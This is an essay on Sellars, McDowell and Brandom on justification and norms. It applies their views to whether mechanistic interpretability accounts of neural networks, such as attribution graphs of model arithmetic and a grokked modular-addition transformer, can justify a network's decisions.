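People with blindsight can respond correctly to things in front of them while reporting that they see nothing. A watchman with this condition might find himself saying "Fire" and nearly always be right. Brandom, who lets other people vouch for an observer's reliability, would allow that the man has observational knowledge. McDowell would say that he has only an inclination to speak, and nothing in view by which to judge whether to trust it. This seems a fair description of what he lacks. It suggests that seeing ordinarily gives people more than a reliable inclination, though not that this extra element must have conceptual content. deVries, who sides with Sellars against McDowell, also thinks that Brandom neglects experience. Iron responds reliably to water by rusting, and deVries doubts that we can distinguish perception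 from rusting just by adding that the perceiver's response is a belief.

### Koons on how the world constrains thought

Koons (2004), in *Disenchanting the World*, argues that conceptual experience doesn't supply the friction that McDowell wants. If an experience gets its content from the person's other beliefs and skills, the same sensation would have a different content for someone with different beliefs. Koons borrows an example from Paul Churchland, who imagined a society whose members perceive things as having high or low pressure of caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat consisted of, where we perceive them as hot or cold. If they and we touch the same stove, the sensation can't settle which concepts to use, because it has no bearing on any question until some concepts are in place.

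Koons thinks that if experience instead has its content intrinsically, whatever the person believes, then that content is magical. McDowell holds that the world itself, as well as our experience of it, lies within the reach of concepts, so trees too would have to be intrinsically conceptual, much as hot things were once thought to contain caloric.

McDowell says in *Reason and Nature* that a fact is simply something true that one can think. So calling the world conceptual means that it consists of thinkable facts, which doesn't attribute a peculiar property to any tree. He can also agree that the content of experience depends on what a person has learned, since his view of upbringing requires it. The watchman had to learn the concept of fire, but once he has it, he can't choose whether the shed looks as though it is on fire.

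The caloric society is a harder case for McDowell, because its members seem to need some reason to give up their concepts. He says that we are always obliged to be ready to revise our ways of thinking, and he could add that their predictions would eventually fail. But then much of the world's influence on thought comes through slow revision of a whole theory, which is closer to coherentism than he suggests.

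Koons's own solution also relies on revision. Like Sellars, he starts from trained habits of response, which people criticise and correct over generations. He holds that beliefs formed by the senses are justified unless someone has grounds to challenge them, partly because the senses are reliable, but he admits that he has no non-circular argument for their reliability. McDowell could reply that, if the senses contribute only reliable causes, people may have only an excuse for holding an unchallenged belief, not a justification.

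### deVries on sensation

Sellars thought that perception combines concepts with sensations, and that sensations make their own causal contribution. McDowell treats a sensation as something we pick out by ignoring part of a complete experience. deVries compares this to resolving an object's motion into three directions, which doesn't imply that a separate force acts along each. He objects that McDowell's view leaves the word "sensory" almost nothing to describe. Careless judgment explains some perceptual mistakes, but someone who is hallucinating may judge with great care. Sellars can trace the hallucination to an abnormal sensation. On deVries's reading, McDowell makes sensory consciousness like a clay that can take only beautiful shapes, because he thinks concepts shape it only when perception is accurate.

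McDowell needn't accept that reading. In a passage quoted in one of the papers in *Reason and Nature*, he says that concepts shape sensory consciousness in any *ostensible* seeing, and people ostensibly see things that aren't there.

deVries has a better objection when he asks how scientists could investigate what sensation contributes if it is only an abstraction. McDowell can say that physiologists are free to study the machinery of the senses, but he says little about how that machinery is related to experience. He also worries that independent sensations would come between us and the world. deVries replies that a window comes between a person and the street, and yet the person sees the street through it. By the same reasoning, the watchman's sensations could help cause his belief without being evidence from which he infers it, and his reason could still be that he sees the shed burning.

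## Brandom on commitments, entitlements and correctness

McDowell and deVries disagree about what happens within a single watchman when he sees a fire. Brandom thinks we cannot understand justification by looking at one person at a time. In *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, Brandom (1995) claims to agree with everything McDowell has written and objects only that McDowell leaves out the social side of the space of reasons. Brandom regards that space as an abstraction from the practice of giving one another reasons and asking for them. He had worked out the details a year earlier in *Making It Explicit*.

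### What a speaker takes on by making a claim

Brandom describes a child of twenty months who toddles into the living room and distinctly says, "The house is on fire." He compares the toddler with his seven-year-old sister, who might say the same words. She knows that if the house is on fire, the family is in danger and should leave, and that smoke and flames in the kitchen would be evidence of it. She also knows that she can't go on to say that nothing is burning. The toddler knows none of this, and Brandom concludes that the toddler hasn't claimed that the house is on fire, because he doesn't know what he would be making himself responsible for.

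For Brandom, to make a claim is to take on a commitment, something the speaker is answerable for. Other people may then ask what entitles her to it, meaning what gives her the right to make the claim. Someone who claims on a hunch that a certain horse will win a race has a commitment but no entitlement. Entitlement can also pass from one claim to another. Someone entitled to say that the house is on fire is also entitled to say that the family should leave, and she can offer the first claim as her reason for the second.

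Brandom presents commitment and entitlement as counterparts of obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making ‘Reasons’ Explicit*, doubts that the comparison holds. One difference is that if I am obliged to do something, I am normally permitted to do it, but I can be committed to a claim that I am not entitled to make.

Brandom also uses commitment and entitlement to explain meaning. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, says that modern philosophers have mostly explained meaning by representation, the relation between a picture and what it pictures. He starts instead from reasoning, and holds that what a claim means depends on what follows from it, what would entitle someone to it, and what it excludes.

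Copper is one of his favourite examples. If I say that a coin is pure copper, I commit myself to its conducting electricity and melting at about 1,085°C, even if I have never thought about melting points. I can choose whether to make the claim, but not what else it commits me to, so people usually commit themselves to more than they realise. A chemist's test would entitle me to the claim. I can't be entitled both to this claim and to the claim that the coin is an electrical insulator, because each rules out the other.

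If the meaning of "copper" depends on all these connections, a chemist and a coin collector who believe different things about copper seem to mean different things by the word, and it's hard to see how they could disagree. For Brandom, using the word requires only a rough practical grasp of what counts for and against a claim, so the collector can use it without knowing the chemistry. He thinks the two can also talk without having identical ideas, but the collector has to work out what the chemist is committed to and decide how much of it to accept.

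### Keeping score

Brandom calls this activity "deontic scorekeeping", where "deontic" means concerned with what is required or permitted. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, he says that the significance of a speech act is how it changes the commitments and entitlements that one attributes and acknowledges. Everyone in a conversation keeps score of everyone, including themselves, and no one's score is the official one.

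Brandom uses commitment and entitlement to explain what we do when we say that someone knows something. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, and Brandom matches each part of the definition with an attitude taken by the person assessing the belief. Suppose you are standing in a dark room and seem to see a candle ten feet away. I take you to believe that there is a candle there, so I attribute a commitment to you. I also think you have good reason to believe it, so I attribute an entitlement. But I know, as you don't, that you are looking into a mirror and that the space behind it is empty. I can't say that you know there is a candle there, because I would have to believe it myself. The third attitude, which corresponds to truth, is therefore to undertake the same commitment. On Brandom's view, when I call your belief true I am agreeing with you, not ascribing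 a further property to the belief as I do when I call it justified.

You can be entitled to a claim without being able to defend it, because someone else may vouch for your reliability, as with the dyer's assistant. Brandom uses this point to criticise philosophers who think reliability can replace reasons.

McDowell rejects Brandom's account. He holds that someone who sees a candle has a justification that rules out there being no candle, while someone facing a mirror who only seems to see one never had that justification. Brandom gives both people the same entitlement and distinguishes them by the assessor's own beliefs. If McDowell is right, an assessor can't fully describe a person's justification without saying whether she sees how things are.

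An invented dispute at a bank shows how scores can differ. Martin, a loan officer, refuses a customer and writes in her file: "She missed two payments last year. She is unlikely to repay." Priya, his manager, has read the same records and agrees. Owen, who handles complaints, has discovered that the bank's own collection system failed on both payment dates, when the money was in the customer's account. He also thinks that even if she had missed two payments, this would be poor evidence against someone with a steady income.

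| Martin's claim | Attitude of the assessor | Priya | Owen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She missed two payments" | Attributes the commitment to Martin | Yes | Yes |
| | Attributes entitlement to Martin | Yes | Yes |
| | Undertakes the commitment personally | Yes | No |
| "She is unlikely to repay" | Attributes the commitment to Martin | Yes | Yes |
| | Attributes entitlement to Martin | Yes | No |
| | Undertakes the commitment personally | Yes | No |

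Priya thinks that Martin knows both things, and Owen thinks that he knows neither. Owen regards the claim about the payments as a reasonable mistake, since Martin trusted the records, much as you trusted your eyes in front of the mirror. But he thinks Martin would have had no right to claim that the customer won't repay even if the first claim had been true. Owen can decline to believe that she won't repay without believing that she will.

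If Owen tells Priya about the breakdown, she will stop believing that the customer missed the payments, but she may still think Martin was entitled to say so. She may change her mind about that too if she finds he ignored a memo warning staff about the fault. She can also hold him to things he doesn't acknowledge. Perhaps he has assured her that his cousin, who has the same income as the customer and also missed two payments, is a safe borrower. Martin sees no conflict, but on Priya's score he is committed to his cousin being both a safe borrower and unlikely to repay, and he can't be entitled to both commitments.

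Owen can describe Martin's belief in words that Martin would refuse to use. He can say that Martin believes, of a customer whose money was there on both dates, that she failed to pay. Brandom thinks we should understand what a claim is about through this difference between its significance for the person who makes it and for the person who attributes it. The two scores are about the same customer, so Martin and Owen can disagree about her.

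Without an official scoreboard, it may be unclear what it means for Owen's score to be right. Brandom holds that commitments and entitlements exist only because people treat one another as having them: "They are not part of the furniture of the prehuman world." So he has to explain how such treatment can be correct or incorrect, and he argues in *Making It Explicit* that two natural explanations fail.

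### Explicit rules

The first is that an act is correct if it follows a rule that someone has stated or could state. Martin's bank might have a manual that tells him to refuse applicants with serious arrears. To follow it, he has to decide what counts as serious. The manual might add that arrears are serious after sixty days, but then Martin has to decide whether to count from the due date or the date the bank asked for payment. A further rule could settle this, but he could misapply that rule as well.

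Brandom takes the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A person can apply any rule correctly or incorrectly. If correctness always came from a rule, applying a rule correctly would require a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on, and nobody could do anything correctly. People obviously do, so some correctness must lie in what they do before anyone states a rule for it. Native speakers, for instance, can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say what is wrong with it.

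The bank's manual is still useful, since it can correct Martin if he already knows how to read and apply most of it. Brandom thinks that rules state norms people were already observing, and that logic plays a similar role. People can treat "The coin is copper" as a reason for "It conducts electricity" before they have the words "if" and "then". Those words let them say that the second claim follows from the first, which others can dispute. The title *Making It Explicit* refers to this step from doing something to saying it.

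### Regularities and Kripke's "quus"

Even if norms are already present in what people do, treating a norm as a regularity in their behaviour leaves it unclear what counts as a mistake, because the same behaviour can fit different regularities. Suppose Martin has refused all forty applicants who had missed two or more payments, and today he approves one. If his pattern is to refuse such applicants, he has departed from it and made a mistake. But his forty refusals fit equally well with a pattern of refusing such applicants until today and approving them from today on, and if that is the right description, he has made no mistake.

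The best-known form of this argument comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines that he has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he says 125. A sceptic then suggests that in the past he used the word "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

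If Kripke meant quus, he should now answer 5. The suggestion is crazy, but the sceptic asks him for a fact about his past that shows it is false. His previous answers don't, because plus and quus agree on every sum he has done. He might say that he learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it means proper counting only for heaps of fewer than 57. Any rule Kripke gives for using one word will contain other words that he must also have used correctly.

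A more promising reply is that Kripke was always disposed to say 125 if someone asked him for 68 + 57, even though nobody had. Kripke objects that his dispositions are finite as well, since some numbers are too long for him to take in before he dies, and that people are disposed to make mistakes. If a boy regularly forgets to carry, and his dispositions settle what he means, then he is correctly computing some other function rather than adding badly. We want to say that he ought to have given a different answer, but a description of what he would say doesn't include what he ought to say.

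Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that he means plus. Brandom draws the narrower conclusion that behaviour alone doesn't determine which regularity is the norm. Divine Curation's *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog post, states the general point that any finite series of performances is consistent with infinitely many norms.

The simplest or most accurate description of a person's behaviour may be the wrong description of what he ought to do. Plus is simpler than quus, and "refuse until today" seems contrived. We prefer simpler descriptions when we predict what people will do, and they usually serve us well. But Martin's actual habit might be complicated, perhaps because he is more lenient after lunch. The complicated description would then predict his decisions better, but his leniency would still be a mistake. Brandom's argument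 doesn't prove that there is no better way to choose among regularities, so a critic could try to find one.

### Punishment and norms

Brandom looks for norms in how people assess one another. In *Making It Explicit* he imagines a community where people may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. The others beat anyone who enters without one. An anthropologist could record all this without words such as "ought", so the beatings may seem to explain the norm.

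But the record of beatings raises the same problem as the record of Martin's refusals. Many different rules fit it, and the community may sometimes beat the wrong person. We have to ask whether someone *deserves* a beating, which is itself a question about what is correct. Brandom also imagines a community that punishes an offender by barring him from the weekly festival. This punishment takes away another entitlement, so nobody could understand it without already understanding entitlement.

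Brandom explains commitments and entitlements by the attitudes of people who treat one another as having them, but he doesn't explain those attitudes by behaviour. He accepts that the explanation never reaches a level free of norms. Divine Curation objects that he needs a way to tell such attitudes apart without already relying on their content. Treating Martin as committed to the customer's being a bad risk differs from treating him as committed to her being a stranger, and if behaviour can't determine the difference, something else must. The objection would succeed if Brandom were trying to reduce norms to something else. Since he isn't, it shows that his account describes how norms relate to one another without explaining how there come to be any.

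### Can everyone be wrong?

Even if commitments and entitlements depend on attitudes, a whole community can be wrong about them. Suppose everyone in a village says the well water is safe. They treat one another as entitled to say so, and nobody has ever had a reason to doubt it. But the water contains arsenic, which won't make anyone ill for twenty years.

Brandom denies that the community has any special authority. In a note to the 1995 paper he warns readers not to think that he gives a community the role other philosophers gave to an individual. He is interested in the relation between one person and another, each of whom keeps her own score. Every villager can distinguish what her neighbour believes about the well from what she herself takes to be true of it, and she can recognise that her own past beliefs were false. She therefore distinguishes what someone believes from what is so.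 That distinction is not limited to one believer at a time, so she can apply it to the whole village.

Brandom supports this with an argument about incompatibility. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, he distinguishes two ways of explaining meaning by use. One starts from how people ought to use words, and the other, the behaviourist's, avoids such terms. He takes the first approach and argues that his two statuses can distinguish claims that a cruder theory would confuse. For example, a villager who is entitled to say either "The water is safe" or "We are all entitled to say that the water is safe" is generally entitled to say the other. But the presence of arsenic rules out the first claim and is compatible with the second. So in their own practice the villagers treat the safety of the water as something other than their agreement about it.

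Brandom can also use the copper example here. I chose to say that the coin was copper, but that didn't settle the temperature at which it would melt. The villagers likewise committed themselves to the water being safe, and the arsenic makes them wrong. Their attitudes explain why the commitment exists but don't determine whether it is true. This seems a good answer to the charge that Brandom turns truth into consensus.

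Brandom has more difficulty allowing for mistakes about the norms themselves. Suppose the villagers call water "safe" whenever it is clear and tastes sweet, and have never connected the word with illness. They may mean what we mean by "safe" and all misunderstand what it takes for water to be safe. Or their word may mean something more like "pleasant to drink", in which case they are right about the well. Their past use of the word fits both interpretations, just as the sums in Kripke's example fit both plus and quus. Their attitudes don't settle which interpretation is right, because no villager has ever treated another as mistaken on this point.

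At the end of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom answers that an outsider who interprets the villagers has to keep score on them using her own commitments, just as they keep score on one another. No one can stand outside all scorekeeping and read off what their word really requires. If so, the villagers may be wrong by the outsider's score, but Brandom can't say that there is a correct score without speaking as one more scorekeeper. He thinks this is all that anyone could reasonably ask for.

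Many critics find Brandom's account of objectivity insufficient. In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, his reply to Jürgen Habermas, Brandom acknowledges that Habermas doubts whether the account ultimately succeeds. Kiryushchenko (2016), in a dissertation on Brandom and McDowell, reports general agreement that their accounts of objective norms leave problems unsolved. He says that Brandom still has to explain how what all the members of a community take to be correct differs from what is correct. Brandom does explain this difference in the case of the arsenic in the well. For the meaning of "safe", however, he mainly explains why we can't help talking as though there were a difference, and a critic can accept that explanation and still ask whether there is one.

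Brandom might say that such a critic wants a different kind of theory. In the 2018 lectures he separates the scientific question of how creatures manage to think from the philosophical question of what counts as thinking, and he addresses only the second. This is a fair reply to someone who complains that he hasn't explained how norms evolved, but it doesn't help with the villagers, because whether they have misused the word "safe" is a question about what counts as using it correctly.

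## The argument that circuits cannot justify, premise by premise

Sellars, McDowell and Brandom developed their views by thinking about people, but those views suggest an argument about neural networks. It concerns mechanistic accounts, which describe a network's internal parts and the causal steps by which they produced an output. Circuits and attribution graphs are examples. The argument runs:

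1. To justify a decision is to show that it has a normative standing, such as being correct, permitted or required.
2. A mechanistic account states only what caused what inside the network.
3. No set of such statements settles, by itself, whether a decision has a normative standing.
4. So no mechanistic account justifies a decision.

In the loan case, for example, the table shows the applicant how much each feature raised or lowered her score, but not whether the bank was right to refuse her.

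Few people would dispute step 1. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition on which a justification explains why a decision is good, whether or not it does so by explaining how someone made it. Even an externalist about knowledge can agree that justification is a standing. She thinks the standing consists in something like reliability, so she will object to step 3 instead.

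Step 3 has to mean that the statements don't support a verdict until someone adds a claim about what counts in favour of what. If "settles" in that step meant "proves beyond doubt", the argument would rule out nearly every justification anyone gives, because people often show that a decision was right by giving good but inconclusive grounds.

### From "is" to "ought"

Step 3 resembles a complaint that the philosopher David Hume made in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He said that writers on morality pass from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Many philosophers have since held that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what ought to be.

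In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior pointed out a difficulty that we can adapt to the loan. "The missed payments added 1.8 to the score" implies that either the missed payments added 1.8 or the bank ought to refuse the loan, because an "either-or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. If that statement counts as normative, we have derived an "ought" from an "is". If it counts as factual, we can add the factual premise that the missed payments did not add 1.8, and then derive from two factual statements that the bank ought to refuse.

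The usual repair starts from the fact that the "ought" in these arguments doesn't affect their validity. We could replace "the bank ought to refuse the loan" with "the moon is made of cheese" and both arguments would still be valid. So we can say that factual premises never imply a conclusion in which the "ought" matters to validity. That seems right, but it is true of other words too. Premises that don't mention mortgages never imply a conclusion in which the word "mortgage" matters to validity, and nobody thinks that mortgages therefore can't be described factually.

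The logical gap therefore doesn't show that facts can't determine what is justified. Statements about hydrogen and oxygen don't logically imply anything about water unless we add that water is H₂O, yet the arrangement of the molecules determines where the water is. Most philosophers also accept that two refusals alike in every other respect, including the applicants, the records, the law and the bank's purposes, can't differ in whether they are justified. In that sense a complete set of facts determines whether the refusal was justified, even if nobody can deduce this from the facts by logic alone.

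But an attribution graph contains very few of these facts. Suppose banks in two countries use the same network, and both refuse identical loan applications partly because of the applicant's postcode. One country forbids lenders to consider postcodes and the other allows it. The two attribution graphs are the same, but only one of the refusals is legal. A naturalist can accept this example, since it shows only that whether a refusal is legal depends on facts outside the network.

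Step 3 therefore has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest version is that facts about what happens inside a network don't settle whether its decision is justified. The ambitious version, which Sellars defends in §5 of his essay, is that no factual statements, of any number or kind, settle this. The argument about circuits needs only the modest version, so a normativist can defend it without first winning the general dispute with naturalists.

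### Mechanisms and laws

McDowell contrasted the space of reasons with the realm of law. Many philosophers of science think mechanisms and laws are different things, and if they are right, it would be a mistake to defend step 2 by saying that circuits belong to the realm of law.

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that cross a narrow space, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, crossing and binding are activities. Explaining the signal means describing how these entities and activities produce it, with no gaps between the stages.

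In "Thinking about Mechanisms", Machamer, Darden and Craver argue that the traditional idea of a universal law of nature has few applications in the biology of nerve cells or molecules. Ohm's law describes part of how nerve cells communicate, but no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. We can still say what would have happened if one base in the DNA had been different, because we know how the mechanism works. In their view, adding an underlying law would explain nothing further.

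Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, go further and argue that a mechanism need not work regularly. The mechanism that releases signalling molecules from a nerve cell works about ten per cent of the time, and a rusty chainsaw may start only now and then. A single chain of events, such as a ball bouncing off a tree and through a window, also counts as a mechanism. They don't deny that biologists look for stable generalisations, which have exceptions and hold only under some conditions. Some of these may be true because of mechanisms. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten (2020), in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, discuss cases where a mechanism gives rise to a law that holds other things being equal.

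Attribution graphs fit this picture well, since each describes one chain of causes for one prompt. The network's weights determine its scores for every input, which makes it far more regular than a nerve cell. But further training changes the weights, so a generalisation about this network's behaviour is hardly a law of nature.

Step 2 would therefore be doubtful if it claimed that circuits belong to the realm of law, but it claims only that a mechanistic account states causes. The philosophers who separate mechanisms from laws agree that mechanisms are causal. McDowell's later view also allows for this, since he came to treat explanation by law as just one example of understanding things without appealing to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) lists reasons and arguments among things that are not mechanisms. The entry grants that there are mechanisms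 by which people reason, but holds that what makes something a reason is a logical relation and not, or not merely, a causal one.

The same entry says that mechanistic explanations must meet certain standards, such as being correct and leaving out what is irrelevant. Step 2 is compatible with this because these standards apply to the explanation, not to the thing it explains. For example, correctness is a standard for a pathologist's account of an infection, not for the infection itself.

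### "Function", "detects" and "error"

Circuit researchers rarely use the purely descriptive language that step 2 suggests. They write that a feature detects something, that a component has a certain function or that the network made an error. These terms seem to describe how things ought to go, as well as how they do go. If a mechanistic account needs them, step 2 is false.

"Error" is the easiest to remove. The "error nodes" in an attribution graph aren't mistakes by the model, and they can be large when its answer is right. *The Validation Gap* (2025) uses the word in its ordinary sense. It finds that the circuits that detect arithmetic errors are structurally similar in several language models. It also finds that the models do most of the arithmetic in their higher layers but check the result in lower ones, before they have fully encoded it. This helps explain why models that can add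 still miss wrong sums. Copying activity from the higher layers into the lower ones made the models much better at detecting these errors.

We could describe all of this without the word "error" by saying that part of the network behaves differently depending on whether the stated total equals the real one. We would still predict the same outputs. We would leave out only that a total that differs from the real one is a mistake, which we knew before anyone looked inside the network.

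"Detects" is harder to replace, because a detector can give a false alarm. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) study a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where nobody had asked for a sum. One measurement had begun at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model was about to predict when this one would end, so the feature was responding to its usual kind of addition.

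If the researchers had found no 6 and no 9, they could have called the activity a false alarm. Someone who says only that the feature becomes active on certain inputs can't call anything a false alarm, and would add the table to the list of inputs. The same list fits many accounts of what the feature is supposed to detect, much as past sums fit both plus and quus. So replacing "detects" with a list loses the idea of a false alarm, although the list predicts the feature's activity just as well.

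Whether this loss matters depends on what functions are. Machamer and colleagues say that to see an activity as a function is to see it in a context that someone takes to be important. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, and we call pumping its function because we care about how the body gets oxygen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver develops this view, holding that our interests determine which of a thing's roles we pick out, but that whether the thing has that role is an objective matter. A lender might describe the loan model's postcode feature as helping to predict default, while a regulator describes it as a stand-in for the applicant's ethnicity. They may both be right about what the feature does, but their descriptions reflect what each of them cares about and add no norm to the network.

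On Justin Garson's stricter view, something is a mechanism for a result only if a process of selection favoured it for producing that result. If training could be such a process, the norm might belong to the network's history and not to the observer, which would seriously challenge step 2. But a graph of what happened on one prompt doesn't show that history.

Labels such as "missed payments" also involve functions. Williams and colleagues explain that philosophers usually take a representation to be an inner part whose function is to carry information about something outside. If we replace the label "missed payments" with "pattern 4417", the contribution is still 1.8 and the total is still 3.5, but the applicant can no longer tell what counted against her. So for her purposes we can't remove the label without loss, and if its meaning depends on a norm, step 2 is too strong.

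The argument can survive this concession. The norm behind a label concerns what a pattern of activity stands for, not whether a bank should refuse a loan. A network might represent postcodes perfectly and still use them to make unjust decisions. A normativist can therefore accept that mechanistic accounts include what the parts represent, as long as step 3 also covers statements about representation.

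A further difficulty comes from how researchers describe their aims. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which are, from lowest to highest, the physical machinery, the algorithm, and the goal of the computation and why it is appropriate. They want explanations of neural networks at the top two levels. An explanation of why a computation is appropriate would go beyond what caused what, and might even supply part of a justification. But the researchers would have to know what the computation was for, and they usually can't learn that by tracing features.

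### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test for step 3 because nobody doubts which answers are right. Lindsey and colleagues traced the parallel paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The rough path starts with a feature for adding something near 57. This leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. The path for the last digit ends in a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the model's answer.

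Suppose the rough path had been slightly off and had produced "near 88". The model would have answered 85, the closest number ending in 5. We could draw a graph for this answer just as we did for 95, with the same parts and connections but different activity on one of the paths. Each graph would explain its answer completely, but neither would show which answer was right. We know that 95 is right because 36 + 59 = 95.

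The researchers actually made a change of this kind when they studied how the model completes academic citations. For a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. It used the same feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, because the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998, as they had expected. Their account of the mechanism therefore explained both the right year and the wrong one.

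The citation also shows that the standard can depend on something outside mathematics. If *Polymer* had suspended publication for a year, volume 36 would have come out in 1996. The model might still have added 36 to 1959 through the same graph, and its answer of 1995 would have been wrong.

Studies of mistakes that models make without any interference support the same conclusion. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes how the language model Llama3-8B does arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each favour answers of a certain kind. On average, more of these neurons were associated with the sums the model got wrong than with those it got right, but they gave the right answer less total support when it failed. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that when a model outputs a wrong digit, its internal state usually still records the correct sum of that column,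 and the mistake comes from a wrong carry. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) gave several models 10,000 sums and classified their mistakes by comparing the answers digit by digit. Misaligned columns and near-miss carries accounted for 92.4% of the mistakes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1.

If these results show that weak support for an answer goes with mistakes, we may well be able to use the circuit to tell which answers are wrong, and that would be useful. But the researchers could find this link only because they had already sorted the answers into right and wrong by doing the sums themselves. If weak support had turned out to go with right answers, they would have concluded that weak support is a good sign, and wouldn't have revised their arithmetic.

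When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph doesn't show this procedure, so the reply is false as a description of what happened. But it does justify the answer, since anyone who follows those steps can see that the sum must be 95. The graph describes what happened accurately, but a reader who can't add couldn't use it to tell whether 95 is right.

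### Addition modulo 113

A network that learned a different kind of addition is a harder case for step 3, because researchers found that it uses an algorithm that provably gives the right answer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

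Their main network had a single layer and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For a long time it did perfectly on those pairs and badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

The trained network treats each number as a rotation around a circle. It represents the inputs $a$ and $b$ by sines and cosines at five frequencies, and combines them with the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The score for each possible answer $c$ is then approximately

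$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(w_k(a+b-c)\right), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}, \quad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}$$

where the numbers $\alpha_k$ say how much each frequency counts. A cosine is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 only after a whole number of turns. When $c$ is the correct answer, $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1 and the score is as high as it can be. For 100 + 50 and the answer 37, the five cosines add up to 5. For the neighbouring answer 38, they add up to about −2, because the waves mostly cancel one another.

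Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by interfering with the network. Removing any of the five frequencies made it much worse, while removing everything else from its output made it better, cutting its remaining loss by 70%. Loss measures how far a network's output falls short of the desired one, so "better" and "worse" already refer to the task the researchers set.

In the first phase of training, roughly 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples and did not use the five frequencies. An equally good account of the network at that point would explain why it was right about a pair it had memorised and, just as well, why it was wrong about a pair it had never seen, because its weights produced both answers.

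Even after training, we can't learn from the account of the network which task to judge it by. Imagine a shop installs it in a till without reading the documentation. It adds small amounts correctly, because addition modulo 113 agrees with ordinary addition when the total is below 113. Then a customer buys items for £100 and £50, and the till charges £37. The shopkeeper will say the network has made a mistake, and the researchers will say it has worked perfectly. They can agree about every weight and every cosine and still disagree about whether it made a mistake, because the algorithm determines which function the network computes, but not which function it ought to compute in a shop.

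Training rewarded addition modulo 113 and nothing else. This seems to favour the researchers, and it may be a good reason to say that the network is for modular addition. But it is a fact about where the weights came from, and the description of how they now produce 37 doesn't include it.

However, the cosine formula describes how the network reached an answer, and with some trigonometry we can use it to prove that any answer produced this way is the sum modulo 113. A researcher could therefore rely on the mechanism to check the network's answer for a particular pair without doing the sum. This is compatible with the claim that mechanistic accounts alone don't justify anything, because the proof also uses the trigonometry and the assumption that the right answer is the sum modulo 113, and neither is a statement about causes in the network. The shopkeeper, who doesn't share that assumption,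 can use the same proof to show that the till is wrong.

### Three readings of the conclusion

The statement that no mechanistic account justifies a decision could mean at least three things:

- A mechanistic account is never itself a justification.
- Nobody can properly cite a mechanistic account in a justification.
- A mechanistic account is irrelevant to whether a decision is justified.

The premises don't support the claim that nobody can cite a mechanistic account in a justification. Step 3 is only that causal statements don't settle a standing *by themselves*, so they may still help settle one when combined with other statements. "All mammals have hearts" doesn't show by itself that a particular animal has a heart, but it does if we add that the animal is a mammal. In the same way, the researcher who relies on the cosine formula cites a mechanistic finding in her justification, and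 that finding provides most of the support.

The claim that mechanistic accounts are irrelevant also fails. If someone can properly cite an account in a justification, it is relevant to that justification. It can also be relevant to a criticism, since an applicant who knows that the law forbids lenders to consider postcodes can cite the 0.9 in the table against the decision. A normativist who accepts steps 1 to 3 can therefore still ask which findings about a network's circuits strengthen or weaken the case for its decisions.

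Steps 1 to 3 support the claim that a mechanistic account is never itself a justification, but that claim faces a good objection. The bank might justify refusing the loan by saying "She missed two payments", which is also a statement of fact with no "ought" in it. If a set of factual statements can't be a justification, this one can't be either, and the argument would show that hardly anyone has ever justified anything.

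A normativist might answer that the bank has left out a premise, such as "Lenders ought to refuse people who have missed two payments", and that adding it completes the justification. But it isn't clear that every justification needs such a premise. If every justification did, we could ask for another premise saying that the first two together justify a refusal, and then for another. This resembles the regress that Brandom uses against explicit rules, so a follower of Brandom, at least, shouldn't say that the table fails as a justification merely because it lacks an "ought".

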